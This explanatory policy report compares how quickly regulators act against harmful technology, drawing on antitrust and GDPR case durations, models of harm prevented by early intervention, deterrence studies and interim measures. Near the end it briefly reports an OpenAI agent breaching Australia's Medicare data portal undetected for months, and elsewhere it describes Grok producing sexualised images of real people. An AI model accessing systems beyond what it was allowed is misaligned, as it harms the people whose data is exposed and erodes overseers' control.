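Larger samples exist for EU competition law. The European Court of Auditors' *The Commission’s EU merger control and antitrust proceedings* (2020) reported that the Commission took around four years on average to close an antitrust investigation with a formal decision, and in several cases up to eight. Some companies added to the delay by answering requests for information four to eight months late, or in the worst cases a year and a half late, and others by offering commitments that would not have solved the competition problem.

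The fullest data come from Steppe, Devroe and colleagues (2024), who could date 190 Commission decisions in *Support Study for the Evaluation of Regulations 1/2003 and 773/2004*. The mean delay was 4.5 years and the median 4.0. Decisions that prohibited an abuse of dominance took longer, 5.6 years on average. Prohibition decisions that followed a formal complaint were the slowest, with a median of 7.2 years. Google Shopping, a case of this kind, was close to that median at 7.6 years from Foundem's complaint.

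Older figures for dominance cases are similar. Dethmers and Blondeel calculated an average of 61 months in *EU enforcement policy on abuse of dominance*. Coca-Cola's case took nine years and Intel's took eight and a half. The Commission took an average of 17.8 months to get from preliminary findings to an infringement decision. The same step took 10 to 17 months in the first three cases that ended in fines under the Digital Services Act, so the newer law may have saved a little time there.

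Cartel cases, in which companies secretly agree on prices or divide up customers, have not become faster. *Cartel Enforcement in the European Union* (Hüschelrath, Laitenberger and Smuda) found an average duration of 50.8 months for 2000–2011, with cases lengthening by almost a month and a half each year. *An Empirical Assessment of the European Commission's Cartel Prosecutions, 2010–2019* (Veljanovski, 2023) found that the average rose from 3.8 years to 5.5 in the last three years of the decade. A newer count by Wouter Wils, cited by the law firm Paul, Weiss (2025), gives an average of 1,841 days, or about five years, for cases concluded between July 2008 and June 2023.

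| Source | Cases | Clock starts at | Average in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Auditors | Antitrust cases; audit covered investigations begun 2010–2017 | Registration of the case | About 48 |
| Steppe and colleagues | 190 antitrust decisions, May 2004 – December 2022 | Complaint or first investigative step, whichever came first | 54 |
| Dethmers and Blondeel | Dominance cases, June 2004 – December 2015 | First procedural step | 61 |
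| Hüschelrath and colleagues | 73 cartel cases, 2000–2011 | Start of the investigation | 51 |
| Veljanovski | Cartel cases, 2010–2016 | Start of the investigation | 46 |
| Veljanovski | Cartel cases, 2017–2019 | Start of the investigation | 66 |

These averages are all longer than the 34 months from exposure to an infringement decision in the thirteen harms, even though most of them count from a later point than exposure. One reason is that only one of the eight infringement decisions in that group came from competition law. The averages probably understate the true delay, because they leave out cases that are still open.

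Veljanovski found that in about half of cartels, the companies seemed to have stopped colluding before a whistleblower approached the Commission. In those cases, a five-year investigation delays punishment and compensation for victims but does not prolong the harm. Google's shopping box and Meta's advertising, by contrast, stayed in place throughout the investigations.

### How long privacy complaints take

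Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes figures that include open cases. Its *One-Stop-Shop Cross-Border Complaints Statistics Report to September 2023* (2023) shows that it had concluded 92% of the cross-border complaints it received in 2018, 84% of those from 2020 and 59% of those from 2022. More than half of the 2022 complaints therefore took less than 21 months. But the remaining 8% from 2018 had been open for at least four years and nine months, and about a quarter of all open complaints were waiting for a larger inquiry to finish.

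Concluded complaints rarely end in a binding decision. The regulator had settled 83% of them amicably, perhaps often to the complainant's satisfaction, but without a ruling that would bind the company in its dealings with anyone else. The pattern continued in 2025, when the Data Protection Commission concluded 208 cross-border complaints, 43% more than the year before. Matheson's *DPC Publishes Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports that 163 of them ended amicably and six in decisions.

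The backlog is also growing. In 2025, 3,385 complaints of all kinds, including domestic ones, entered the Data Protection Commission's handling process and 2,569 left it (*Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Two-thirds of those that left had arrived before 2025.

noyb, the privacy group that brought the complaints against Meta, keeps a record of its own cases. Its page on the Austrian regulator, noyb's *dsb austria*, showed in 2024 that closed complaints had taken just under two years on average, while pending ones had already waited more than two years and seven months. Anyone who looked only at the closed complaints would have badly underestimated the wait. Many of these cases were in the hands of another country's lead authority, so Austria was not responsible for all of the delay.

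In an older count of more than 800 cases, noyb found that 85.9% had no decision and that more than 58% had been waiting for over 18 months. noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) gives 460 pending cases. This lower number does not prove that authorities have become faster, since noyb filed only 21 new complaints in 2025 and a case can end without a decision. noyb's record is also a poor guide to the average complaint, because noyb campaigns for stricter enforcement and brings complaints against large companies over disputed points of law.

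Even a simple request for data can take years to enforce, though. A company normally has one month to give people a copy of their data. After a 2019 complaint about one such request, the Austrian authority took five and a half years to order YouTube to comply fully, Digital Watch's *Noyb wins GDPR case against Youtube* reported.

Fines are rarer still. noyb's *Data Protection Day* calculates that 1.3% of the cases before EU data protection authorities resulted in one. The fines on Meta, Clearview and OpenAI are therefore unusual, and their timing is a poor guide to the other 98.7% of cases.

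### What separates fast cases from slow ones

Procedure has the clearest effect on the delay. Four of the six fast cases began with an emergency or interim order. In the other two, Indonesia blocked Grok and TikTok gave way to the threat of an interim order. All five slow measures came from ordinary procedures.

The best evidence comes from cases in which two procedures dealt with the same conduct, because the product and the company are the same in both. Italy suspended WhatsApp's rule in 68 days, while the Commission's main case is still open. A Dutch court ruled on Grok 35 days after the application, while Ofcom and the Commission have each spent more than ten months without a decision. However, an interim order can be made sooner because it requires less proof than a final decision.

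Ordinary cases also vary in length. Steppe and colleagues found that dominance cases took 4.0 years on average when they ended in commitments and 5.7 years when the Commission issued a prohibition by the normal route. Veljanovski found that settled cartel cases were about a year shorter than contested ones. These gaps may exist partly because companies settle the simpler cases.

New legal theories take longer, but it is hard to say by how much because none of the larger studies measured novelty. Comparing Google's shopping and advertising cases suggests that novelty and the failed settlement together added about two and a half years. Yet Italy restricted ChatGPT, then a very new kind of product, ten days after the leak, partly because its lack of an age check was obvious.

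The delay may therefore depend more on what an authority has to prove than on whether the technology or the theory is new. Hüschelrath and colleagues similarly found that cartel cases in which companies had fixed both prices and quantities were 26 months shorter than those about prices alone, probably because agreements on quantities need detailed records. A witness from inside the cartel shortened a case by almost ten months. TikTok's missing risk assessment likewise made the Commission's case easier to prove.

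In Meta's case, objections from other countries and the European Data Protection Board's ruling account for about a quarter of the delay, and Ireland's own investigation took most of the rest. The case therefore only partly supports the popular explanation that privacy cases are slow because several authorities must agree. A single enforcer can also be slow. The Commission took two years from opening its case against X to fining the company, although it needed no other authority's consent.

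The Commission nevertheless wants to apply the same model to consumer law, where it can now only coordinate national authorities. In November 2026 it proposed to investigate the largest cases itself and impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover, according to Xinhua's *EU proposes stronger online consumer protections, direct fining powers* (2026). The European Parliament and the member governments have yet to agree. If they do, the Commission would no longer have to coordinate many national cases, but it would need enough staff to take them on.

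National authorities could act quickly against Clearview and DeepSeek because neither had an EU office, but for the same reason the companies had little to fear from ignoring them. Meta's Irish headquarters slowed its case down but meant that regulators could fine the company. The November proposal would require companies from outside the EU to appoint a legal representative there. The GDPR already has a similar rule, which DeepSeek had not followed, so the new requirement is likely to help mainly with companies that want to stay in the European market.

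How much a company would lose by switching off a feature affects when the feature effectively stops more than it affects the date of any decision. TikTok, X (with Grok's images) and Character.AI each restricted a feature before any authority had legally required it, and each could keep the rest of its product.

Being easy to change does not guarantee that a feature will be changed quickly if it earns money, as X's checkmarks did. Meta had far more at stake because personalised advertising brought in most of its revenue. For ten months after the infringement decision, it kept showing users these advertisements without asking for their consent.

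## What these delays mean for harms that scale in days

How much damage a delay allows depends on how the harm develops over time. Across the thirteen harms, the median wait from exposure to a first binding measure was 21 months. Grok's account posted an estimated three million sexualised images in 11 days. An authority working at the median speed would have acted after that burst had ended, but it could still prevent most of a harm that would otherwise last ten years.

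### How much harm a stop prevents

Let H(t) be the total harm done by day t, and let T be the day on which the harm would end if nobody intervened. A measure that takes full effect at the end of day L cannot undo what has already happened, so it prevents only H(T) − H(L). As a share of the total, that is

1 − H(L)/H(T)

Imagine three products that would each harm 30,000 people in 30 days if nobody acted. The first harms 1,000 people a day. The second harms about 30 people in its first three days, and the number harmed doubles in each three-day period after that. The third harms 3,000 people a day for ten days, until its users lose interest. The table shows the share of each product's harm that stopping it would prevent.

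| Stop at the end of | Steady harm | Doubling harm | Burst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day 3 | 90% | 99.9% | 70% |
| Day 10 | 67% | 99% | 0% |
| Day 15 | 50% | 97% | 0% |
| Day 27 | 10% | 50% | 0% |

When harm is steady, each day of delay adds the same amount of harm. A decision after two years would prevent 80% of a harm that would otherwise last ten years, but none of a harm that lasts only 30 days.

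The percentages for doubling harm make delay seem less serious because half of the month's harm falls in the last three days. But by day 15 the product has hurt only about 900 people, so an authority may see no reason to hurry. Waiting from day 27 to day 30 adds as many victims as all the days before. Such growth cannot last, since the product would harm everyone in the world in about twelve weeks. Once growth slows, the harm may settle at a steady level or die out.

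### Grok's eleven days

Three million images over 11 days is an average of about 273,000 a day. At that rate, a complete stop at the end of the second day, 30 December, would have prevented about 2.5 million images (82%), while an order two years later would have prevented none.

This calculation assumes that the stop took effect immediately, that users did not switch to another tool, and that the burst would have ended on 8 January anyway. The burst probably ended then because X limited the feature. If X had done nothing, an early order would have prevented more harm.

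The calculation also wrongly assumes a constant rate. Conger and colleagues report that Grok posted 311,762 images of all kinds in the nine days before Musk shared his bikini picture on 31 December, and 4.4 million from that day to 8 January. The Decoder's total, which starts two days earlier, is 4.6 million. The first two days therefore seem to account for only about 4% of the images, so a stop at the end of the second day might have prevented about 96%. These percentages are rough because the two totals come from separate counts.

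The daily volume is uncertain too. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) cites researcher Genevieve Oh, who found about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day in early January. At that rate, a stop after two days would have prevented about 1.4 million images instead of 2.5 million. The share prevented would still be 82%, because it depends only on how the images were spread across the days.

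The number of images also differs from the number of victims. For example, the Mr. Deepfakes forum had about 11 videos for each person depicted, according to research cited by Conger and colleagues.

No authority could realistically have ordered a stop on the second day, because the public did not yet know about the images. Reuters reported the surge on 3 January, the sixth day. A complete stop that evening would have prevented 45% of the images if the rate was constant, and slightly more than half if most of them came after 31 December. But companies usually get time to comply. The Commission gave Meta five working days to restore its WhatsApp terms. The same period from 3 January would have run until 9 January, after the surge had ended. Only action by X, or safeguards built in before the launch, could have prevented most of the images.

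### What a late decision can still do

A decision that comes after the harm has ended can still help victims obtain compensation. In EU competition law, a national court cannot contradict the Commission's finding of an infringement, so companies claiming damages do not have to prove the breach again. Money can make up for a comparison site's lost sales, but it is a poorer remedy for a woman whose photo strangers have turned into a fake nude.

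A late decision can also establish what the law requires, which makes the next case easier. The private settlements over Character.AI's chatbots did not establish this.

The largest benefit may be deterrence. The economists Davies and Ormosi modelled the harm done by cartels and estimate that deterrence removes at least twice as much of it as detection does. By their cautious figures, the cartels that authorities catch account for at most a sixth of the harm that cartels could do.

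Delay weakens a fine because money due later is worth less today. A company that can earn 10% a year on its money needs only €99 million now to pay a €120 million fine, the amount X received, in two years:

€120 million ÷ 1.10² ≈ €99 million

The two-year delay reduces the weight of the fine by 17%. If the company has only a one-in-five chance of being fined, the weight falls by 80%, to €24 million. A fine that was sure to come would have to be about 17 years away to carry so little weight.

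For some offences the chance may be lower still. *A Tip of the Iceberg?* applied a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations and concluded that authorities discover less than a fifth of the firms in cartels. Cartels operate in secret, though. A company that acts openly, as X did when it sold checkmarks, has to guess whether the authority will act and how hard it will fight.

Deterrence depends as much on the gain from breaking the law as on the chance of a fine, and delay weakens it more by increasing the gain. Suppose an illegal feature earns €2 million a month and the chance of a €120 million fine is one in five. If the authority takes two years to stop the feature and impose the fine, the company can expect to earn about €44 million in today's money and lose about €20 million to the fine, so breaking the law is profitable. If the authority takes six months, the company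 can expect to earn only €12 million and lose about €23 million. Almost all of the difference comes from the 18 months of lost earnings rather than from the earlier fine.

A fine that grows with the length of the breach, as fines in EU competition law do, recovers some of that extra gain.

### Does swift punishment deter more?

The Italian philosopher Cesare Beccaria argued in 1764 that prompt punishment is more useful because people connect it more closely with the crime. Researchers have rarely tested this, and most of the evidence is about individuals.

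The best test is *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* (Dušek and Traxler, 2024), which studied speeding tickets in a town near Prague, where automatic cameras recorded every passing car. When the system was new, a backlog delayed many tickets by up to three months. Later, the researchers had the town's software process about 11,000 tickets in random order, so some went out within four days of the offence and others mostly two to four weeks after it.

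Drivers who received a ticket became 34% to 44% less likely to speed. The effect lasted and was about as large for late tickets as for prompt ones, although 48% of the economists and criminologists whom Dušek and Traxler surveyed expected swiftness to play a major role. But drivers were 7% to 9% less likely to pay on time if the ticket took more than four weeks, perhaps because they took the delay as a sign of weak enforcement.

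But drivers slowed down only once the ticket arrived, so prompt tickets reduced speeding sooner. Similarly, a company may learn no more from a quick decision than from a slow one, but the quick decision ends the harm earlier. The comparison is limited because the fines were about $40 and even the longest delays were much shorter than those in most regulatory cases.

Other studies give mixed results. In *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), volunteers guessed cards for money and could cheat, at a 25% risk of a fine and a short suspension. Punishment deterred them equally well whether they learned the outcome and paid immediately or did both later. It worked less well when only one of the two was delayed. The delay lasted two rounds of a game, so the result is weak evidence about waiting years for a regulator.

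*Classical deterrence theory revisited*, by Abramovaite, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues, compared 41 police areas in England and Wales from 1994 to 2008. The time from offence to the end of court proceedings affected theft, but not burglary or violence. A higher rate of detection reduced both theft and burglary. A Hawaiian probation programme that punished violations immediately had encouraging early results, but later trials of similar programmes failed to reproduce them. Dušek and Traxler point out that the Hawaiian programme also changed the certainty and severity of punishment.

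Two studies of business suggest that regular, visible enforcement matters. One of them, *Short memories?*, examined leaks of confidential information by company insiders in the United States. Action by the financial markets regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, reduced leaks immediately, and tougher sanctions changed behaviour for about 24 months. If technology companies react similarly, one large fine every few years would leave long periods with little deterrence.

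*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) studied press releases in which the US workplace safety regulator named companies that had broken its rules. One press release improved other workplaces' compliance as much as 210 inspections would have. The American Economic Association reports 73% fewer violations at other companies within about three miles of the one named. Employers apparently feared how their workers would react, so publicity may have less effect on a platform whose users have no alternative.

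In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said that a fine on another organisation would influence their own company's compliance, compared with 67.4% for a fine on their own company. These figures reflect respondents' opinions, and the survey did not measure companies' behaviour.

The type of penalty may matter too. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, found that higher speeding fines in Queensland, Australia, reduced reoffending only slightly on their own. When the higher fines came with extra penalty points, reoffending fell by 4.6 percentage points, although more drivers also named someone else as the offender. Drivers who accumulate enough points can lose their licence. For a company, the nearest equivalent is an order that takes a product off the market.

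### When is it worth risking a mistake?

An authority that acts early has less evidence, so it will sometimes halt something lawful. Whether that risk is worth taking depends on how much harm a mistaken halt would do compared with a mistaken delay.

Let p be the probability that the conduct is unlawful and harmful, h the harm that a halt would prevent each day if it is, and c the daily cost of the halt if it is not. On average, halting the conduct prevents ph of harm a day and imposes (1 − p)c in needless costs. It is worthwhile when the first amount is larger, which means when

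p > c/(c + h)

Suppose an authority suspects that a chatbot feature gives teenagers dangerous advice. If the suspicion is right, suspending the feature prevents harm worth €600,000 a day. If it is wrong, the suspension costs the company and its users €200,000 a day. Suspending the feature is worthwhile on average if the probability that the suspicion is right exceeds 200,000 ÷ 800,000, or 25%. At a probability of 40%, the average net benefit is €120,000 a day, even though the suspicion is more likely to be wrong than right.

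The threshold falls as the daily harm rises. If the harm doubled to €1.2 million a day, a probability above 14% would be enough to justify a halt. After a burst ends, h is close to zero and the threshold approaches 100%, because a halt would still have costs but would prevent almost no harm. An authority that waits for better evidence of a burst may therefore need much stronger evidence by the time it acts.

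Authorities rarely know h or c. Even in hindsight, no one can say whether the Garante was above the threshold when it restricted ChatGPT, because the studies of the ban cover only its costs.

The cases described so far are too few to show whether fast orders are wrong more often than slow ones. Courts have stopped both the IMS Health order, which was fast, and the Garante's fine on OpenAI, which was slow, though the court stopped the fine only on jurisdictional grounds.

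Slow procedures also burden companies that turn out to have done nothing wrong. The SEC can exercise power over a company by leaving an investigation undecided, which the CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026) calls "regulation by delay." The company may drop a lawful product to be safe, and it has no decision to appeal.

The formula leaves out some of the strongest objections to acting early. Suspending a chatbot or a social media feature can silence lawful speech, and a daily sum in euros is a poor measure of what speakers and listeners lose. Other governments may also use a weakly justified suspension as a precedent for silencing their critics, and an authority that loses in court may hesitate the next time a suspension is justified.

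The formula also allows a later gain to offset any loss. But a start-up may go bankrupt during a mistaken suspension, and a teenager who has died cannot be compensated. If only one kind of mistake is permanent, an authority has reason to accept more of the reversible kind than the formula implies. It can lift an order as soon as new evidence weighs against it.

### Which delay matters for which harm

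When a harm scales in days, the most important delay is the time from its onset to the action that stops it, measured in days or even hours. Whether the infringement decision then takes two years or three affects only compensation, deterrence and the clarity of the law.

But a burst of harm on one product can be part of a lasting trend. Abraham and colleagues found that reported incidents with self-driving cars rose and fell repeatedly, while those involving deepfakes, realistic fake images and recordings made with AI, rose to a higher level and stayed there. A decision on Grok that comes far too late for the January images could still influence how other companies build their image tools.

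For harm that accumulates slowly, such as Google's treatment of rival shopping services or Meta's advertising without consent, the important delay is the time until the first binding measure that the company obeys. Shortening that delay by a month prevents about a month of harm. When outsiders cannot see the conduct, the time from onset to exposure may matter more than anything an authority does later. For Replika, halving the Garante's response time would have shortened a total delay of more than five years by about two weeks.

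Some slow harm becomes permanent along the way, as it did for Foundem, which closed before the Commission's decision.

For irreversible harm, even an order issued on the day of exposure comes too late for the first victims. Regulation therefore needs to shorten the delay between the first sign of danger, which often only the company can see, and effective safeguards. This is the purpose of duties such as the risk assessment TikTok should have completed before launching TikTok Lite's rewards.

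The time until removal also matters for intimate images, because people can copy an image for as long as it is online. Grok turned one child's "before-school selfie" into a picture of her in a bikini. According to Engadget, the picture was still on X on 15 January, a week after the burst ended.

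## Interim tools that shorten the delay

Most of the authorities described so far can act before deciding a case, but some need much more proof than others. The European Commission went 15 years without making an interim order in a competition case, largely because the legal test was so demanding. California took a robotaxi company's driverless cars off the road 22 days after one of them dragged a pedestrian, without first having to win a case against the company.

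| Tool | Who decides | What the applicant or authority must show | Speed so far | Main protection for the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU competition law | European Commission | Likely infringement, and an urgent risk of serious and irreparable damage to competition | 112 days (Broadcom), 187 days (Meta) | Right to reply first, review by EU courts |
| GDPR urgent procedure | Any national authority concerned | Exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights | 10 days after a relevant court ruling (Norway) | Order lapses within three months |
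| Digital Services Act | European Commission | Likely infringement, and an urgent risk of serious damage to users | 2 days, by threat alone (TikTok Lite) | Fixed duration, review by EU courts |
| US preliminary injunction | A court | Usually likely success, irreparable harm, and a favourable balance of hardship and public interest | Days to months | A judge decides, and private claimants usually post security |
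| UK Online Safety Act | A court, at Ofcom's request | Likely breach, and harm too grave to wait | Not "particularly speedy", according to Ofcom | A judge decides |

### Proving irreparable harm

Regulation 1/2003 has governed the Commission's competition procedure since May 2004. Article 8 lets the Commission issue an interim order if it makes a *prima facie* finding, meaning an infringement looks likely on a first examination of the evidence. The Commission must also show that waiting risks serious and irreparable damage to competition. One rival's losses are not enough if the market as a whole would recover.

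The European Court of Auditors found that the need to prove irreparable harm kept the Commission from using this power until October 2019, when it made the order against Broadcom. The Commission also feared that an interim procedure would slow the main case and that a premature order could itself damage competition.

Irreparable harm is hard to prove because the Commission has to predict it. The Commission must show, before most of the damage has happened, that rivals could not win their customers back once the conduct stopped. Past cases can support the prediction. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, defended the WhatsApp order partly with "lessons learned" from earlier technology cycles that had entrenched a few very large companies, according to MLex's *Acute risk to AI market triggered need for Meta action*.

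Some national authorities have an easier test for interim orders than the Commission does, even when they apply EU competition law. Gürer, Duval and Dibbits, lawyers at Linklaters, report that 15 national authorities use the Commission's standard and 12 use a less demanding one. Austria requires only prima facie evidence of an infringement. France requires serious and immediate harm, which need not be irreparable and can be harm to the company that complained. France made interim orders in 15 cases between 2007 and 2017, according to a count cited in *What Agenda for the Second Term of Commissioner Vestager?* (Todino and Schou, 2019). The Commission made none in those years.

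However, regulators can act quickly even under a strict test. Italian law uses much the same words as Article 8, and Italy issued a binding order against Meta 27 days after it opened its interim procedure. The Commission has to complete more steps, including a consultation of the national authorities, and it had to repeat some of them because of Meta's new fee.

In July 2025 the Commission began a consultation on Regulation 1/2003 that asked whether to revise the test or simplify the procedure so that it could act even in cases of extreme urgency, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Many of the 82 respondents supported a new test, although companies and their lawyers generally wanted safeguards with any new investigative powers. The Commission planned to publish its proposal in the third quarter of 2026 and expected the EU's governments to adopt it in 2027 or 2028 (European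 Commission, *Revision of Regulation 1/2003*, 2025). It does not appear to have published one by early December 2026.

### A lower bar for platforms

Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)* shows that Article 70 of the Digital Services Act lets the Commission order interim measures only if it has a prima facie finding and there is an urgent risk of "serious damage" to a platform's users. The damage does not have to be irreparable, whereas the Digital Markets Act, negotiated at about the same time, kept the stricter wording of competition law. A court might still read part of the stricter test into the Digital Services Act, because *DSA Recital 142* describes interim measures as a way to avoid developments that would be "very difficult to reverse".

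No court has had to decide this, since the Commission does not appear to have made an interim order under the Act. The Commission only had to threaten one in the TikTok Lite case, and it did not use the power in the Grok case.

Blocking a whole platform is much harder. The Commission must first exhaust every other power, and the infringement must still be causing serious harm. Even then, it can only ask the national regulator in the platform's home country to consider a restriction, according to *Requests for access restrictions and cooperation with national courts*. Because this is a last resort against a company that refuses to comply, it would rarely save time.

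### Urgent orders on personal data

A data protection authority in charge of a case can limit or ban a company's use of data at any point, which is how Italy restricted ChatGPT, Replika and DeepSeek. If another country's authority leads the case, a national authority can impose a temporary ban under Article 66 of the GDPR, as Norway did against Meta. A temporary ban requires exceptional circumstances and an urgent need to protect people's rights, but not proof of irreparable harm.

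The European Data Protection Board applies the test more strictly when an authority wants a lasting or Europe-wide measure. In May 2021 Hamburg's authority banned Facebook from using German WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, then asked the Board to extend the ban to the rest of Europe. The Board refused that July because Hamburg had not shown urgency, and it asked Ireland to investigate instead. Norway's request succeeded two years later, when an infringement decision already existed and Meta had not complied.

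The Board is supposed to rule on an urgent request within two weeks. It ruled 31 days after Norway applied, still far faster than the 55 months the ordinary case took.

### Injunctions in American courts

An American regulator usually has to ask a court for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the judge decides the case. The Supreme Court set out the general test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* in 2008. The applicant must be likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardship must favour the applicant, and the order must be in the public interest.

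The Federal Trade Commission's (FTC's) own statute sets an easier test. The judge weighs the FTC's likelihood of success against the interests on both sides, and the FTC does not have to prove irreparable harm separately. The FTC regularly uses the statute to freeze the assets of suspected fraudsters. In an emergency, a judge can grant a temporary restraining order within days, even without hearing the other side, but an order made that way lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it.

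No American court is known to have used these powers against a companion chatbot. One obstacle is causation, since the maker can argue that something else led to a teenager's death. Another is the First Amendment. Courts are especially reluctant to prohibit speech before a trial, and they have not settled whether a chatbot's output counts as speech.

### Ofcom asks for a direct power

British law lets Ofcom seek two kinds of court order against an online service, which it calls "business disruption measures". One makes other businesses, such as payment companies and advertisers, stop dealing with the service. The other makes internet providers or app stores restrict access to it. On 6 October 2026 Oliver Griffiths, who runs Ofcom's online safety work, explained to a House of Lords committee why these measures are slow.

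In his letter *Online Safety Act*, Griffiths (2026) wrote that to get an interim order, Ofcom must show that the service is probably breaking the law and that the harm is too serious to wait for the end of the investigation. He said that in practice this takes about as much evidence as a full order. Such a power saves little time, because Ofcom has to do most of the investigation before using it.

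He suggested that reasonable grounds to suspect a breach should be enough in urgent cases with a risk of serious harm. Ofcom would still have to go to court, so the committee might consider letting Ofcom itself order a service to take interim action, with "appropriate limits and safeguards".

Griffiths also wanted orders that automatically cover copies of a blocked site, and orders against sites that have stopped breaking the law but could easily start again. At present, a site can escape an order by blocking British users for as long as Ofcom is interested in it.

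According to the letter, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 companies under the Online Safety Act, worth over £7 million in total. Two companies had paid a combined £135,000, less than 2% of the total. Most of the companies are small and based overseas, and some chose countries where company registers contain little information about owners. Griffiths expects larger companies to be more likely to pay. He would like to be able to restrict a service for not paying, which the law does not currently allow.

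A direct power might have made a difference in the Grok case. On 5 January 2026 Ofcom could only ask X for an explanation, although the images were public and Ofcom had good reason to suspect a breach. With that power, it could have ordered X to switch off image editing that day, four days before X limited the feature. But the order could not have stopped people from creating images in the standalone Grok app.

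### What protects a company that is in the right

A company's strongest protection is the right to reply before the order is issued. The Commission sent Broadcom and Meta its preliminary findings and gave them time to answer, and Meta also had an oral hearing. These steps partly explain why the two orders took months.

A company can ask the president of the EU's General Court to suspend the order. It must have a prima facie case and show that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, according to a ruling published by BAILII. Lost money rarely qualifies because a court can usually award compensation later. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to suspend its obligations under the Digital Markets Act but failed for this reason in February 2024, IRIS Merlin reported.

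A company may fail to get a regulatory duty suspended even if it would suffer irreparable harm. Amazon persuaded a judge to suspend its duty under the Digital Services Act to publish an archive of its advertisements, but the Court of Justice reversed the suspension in March 2024. A&L Goodbody's *EU General Courts refuse interim measures to suspend DSA obligations* gives the reasoning in such cases: a company that eventually won could take its archive down again, its survival was not at stake, and a delay would undermine the law's purpose.

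In competition law, the Commission must show serious and irreparable harm to impose interim measures, and the company must show the same to escape them. Under the Digital Services Act, the Commission needs to show only a risk of serious damage, but the company still has to show irreparable harm. When a company is wrongly accused of a breach, it is therefore more exposed to interim measures as a platform under the Act than as a dominant company under competition law.

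Compensation for a mistaken order is also hard to get. The EU pays damages only if the Commission seriously overstepped its powers, so a company bears the loss from an honest mistake. In the United States, a private claimant normally has to deposit security that can cover the other side's losses, but federal agencies are exempt.

### California suspends Cruise

When a company needs an authority's permit to operate, the authority can withdraw the permit without first winning a case.

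On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars with immediate effect.

The DMV's two main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public use and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise's first presentation did not include footage of the dragging, but Cruise said it had shown the full video. The DMV received its own copy on 13 October and acted 11 days later, so half of the 22 days passed before it had the crucial evidence.

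Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States. The penalties took much longer. The federal road safety regulator imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024 for incomplete crash reports, and Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine that November for a false report. By then, Cruise's driverless cars had been off California's roads for more than a year.

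The DMV also took a smaller step in August 2023. The day after a Cruise taxi collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its fleet, and Cruise agreed. A regulator that controls a permit can get a quick concession because the company knows it could lose the permit.

Permits delay even safe products. That wait may be acceptable for a few hundred taxis, but requiring a permit for every new chatbot feature would hold up thousands of harmless features and need a large staff of examiners. The taxi permit did not prevent the October accident, but it limited how many cars were on the road when the fault appeared.

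### Deadlines for removing images

A removal deadline puts the duty to act quickly on the platform. The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after the person shown sends a valid request. It covers realistic AI-generated images as well as photographs. Platforms must also make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies they know about. They had until 19 May 2026 to set up a procedure for removal requests, and the FTC can seek penalties from those that ignore requests.

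In India, rules that took effect in February 2026 give platforms three hours to remove content after an order from a court or the government, down from 36. For complaints about intimate images, the limit fell from 24 hours to two.

Under these deadlines, a victim who has found the image does not have to wait for an investigation of the platform. But the deadline starts only when someone requests removal. During the Grok surge, removing each image two days after a complaint would not have slowed the production of new ones. The American law would also not have covered many of the pictures, because its definition of an intimate image requires nudity or sexual conduct. The schoolgirl whose selfie Grok turned into a bikini picture might have had no claim under it.

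Civil liberties groups object that short time limits encourage platforms to delete content before checking it. The Take It Down Act protects a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith and does not require it to offer the poster an appeal, so the platform risks almost nothing by granting a false request. India's three-hour limit is more worrying because it applies to government orders about many kinds of content, possibly including political criticism, and leaves little time for a person to review each order.

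### Reporting incidents

Other rules are meant to expose harm sooner by requiring companies to report it themselves. The EU's AI Act requires this for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or law enforcement.

| Law | Deadline for the report |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| EU AI Act, death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act, other serious incidents | 15 days |
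| California, critical safety incident | 15 days |
| California, imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours |
| New York, safety incident, from January 2027 | 72 hours |

SpringLex's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* reproduces the text that sets the two-day reporting limit, and AI CERTs lists all three European limits. The national authority must then take appropriate measures within seven days of the report, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30*. If everyone met these limits, an authority would respond within 9 to 22 days of the company becoming aware of the incident, but "appropriate measures" could mean only a request for information.

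The European duty may also have little effect yet. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the duty's starting date, but the main rules on high-risk systems start no earlier than December 2027. Until those rules apply, it is unclear which systems the duty covers. Companion chatbots are generally not on the high-risk list.

The American laws apply to developers of the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026 and mainly concerns death, injury and the risk of catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect a year later.

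Without such a duty, a government can take months to learn of a problem. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

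Three months is far longer than any limit in the table, but those limits might not have applied even if the breach had happened in California. Nobody is known to have been injured, and a breach with minor effects would not normally count as a critical safety incident there. The deadlines also start only when a company discovers or identifies an incident, so a company that monitors its agents badly could report an incident long after it happened without missing the deadline.

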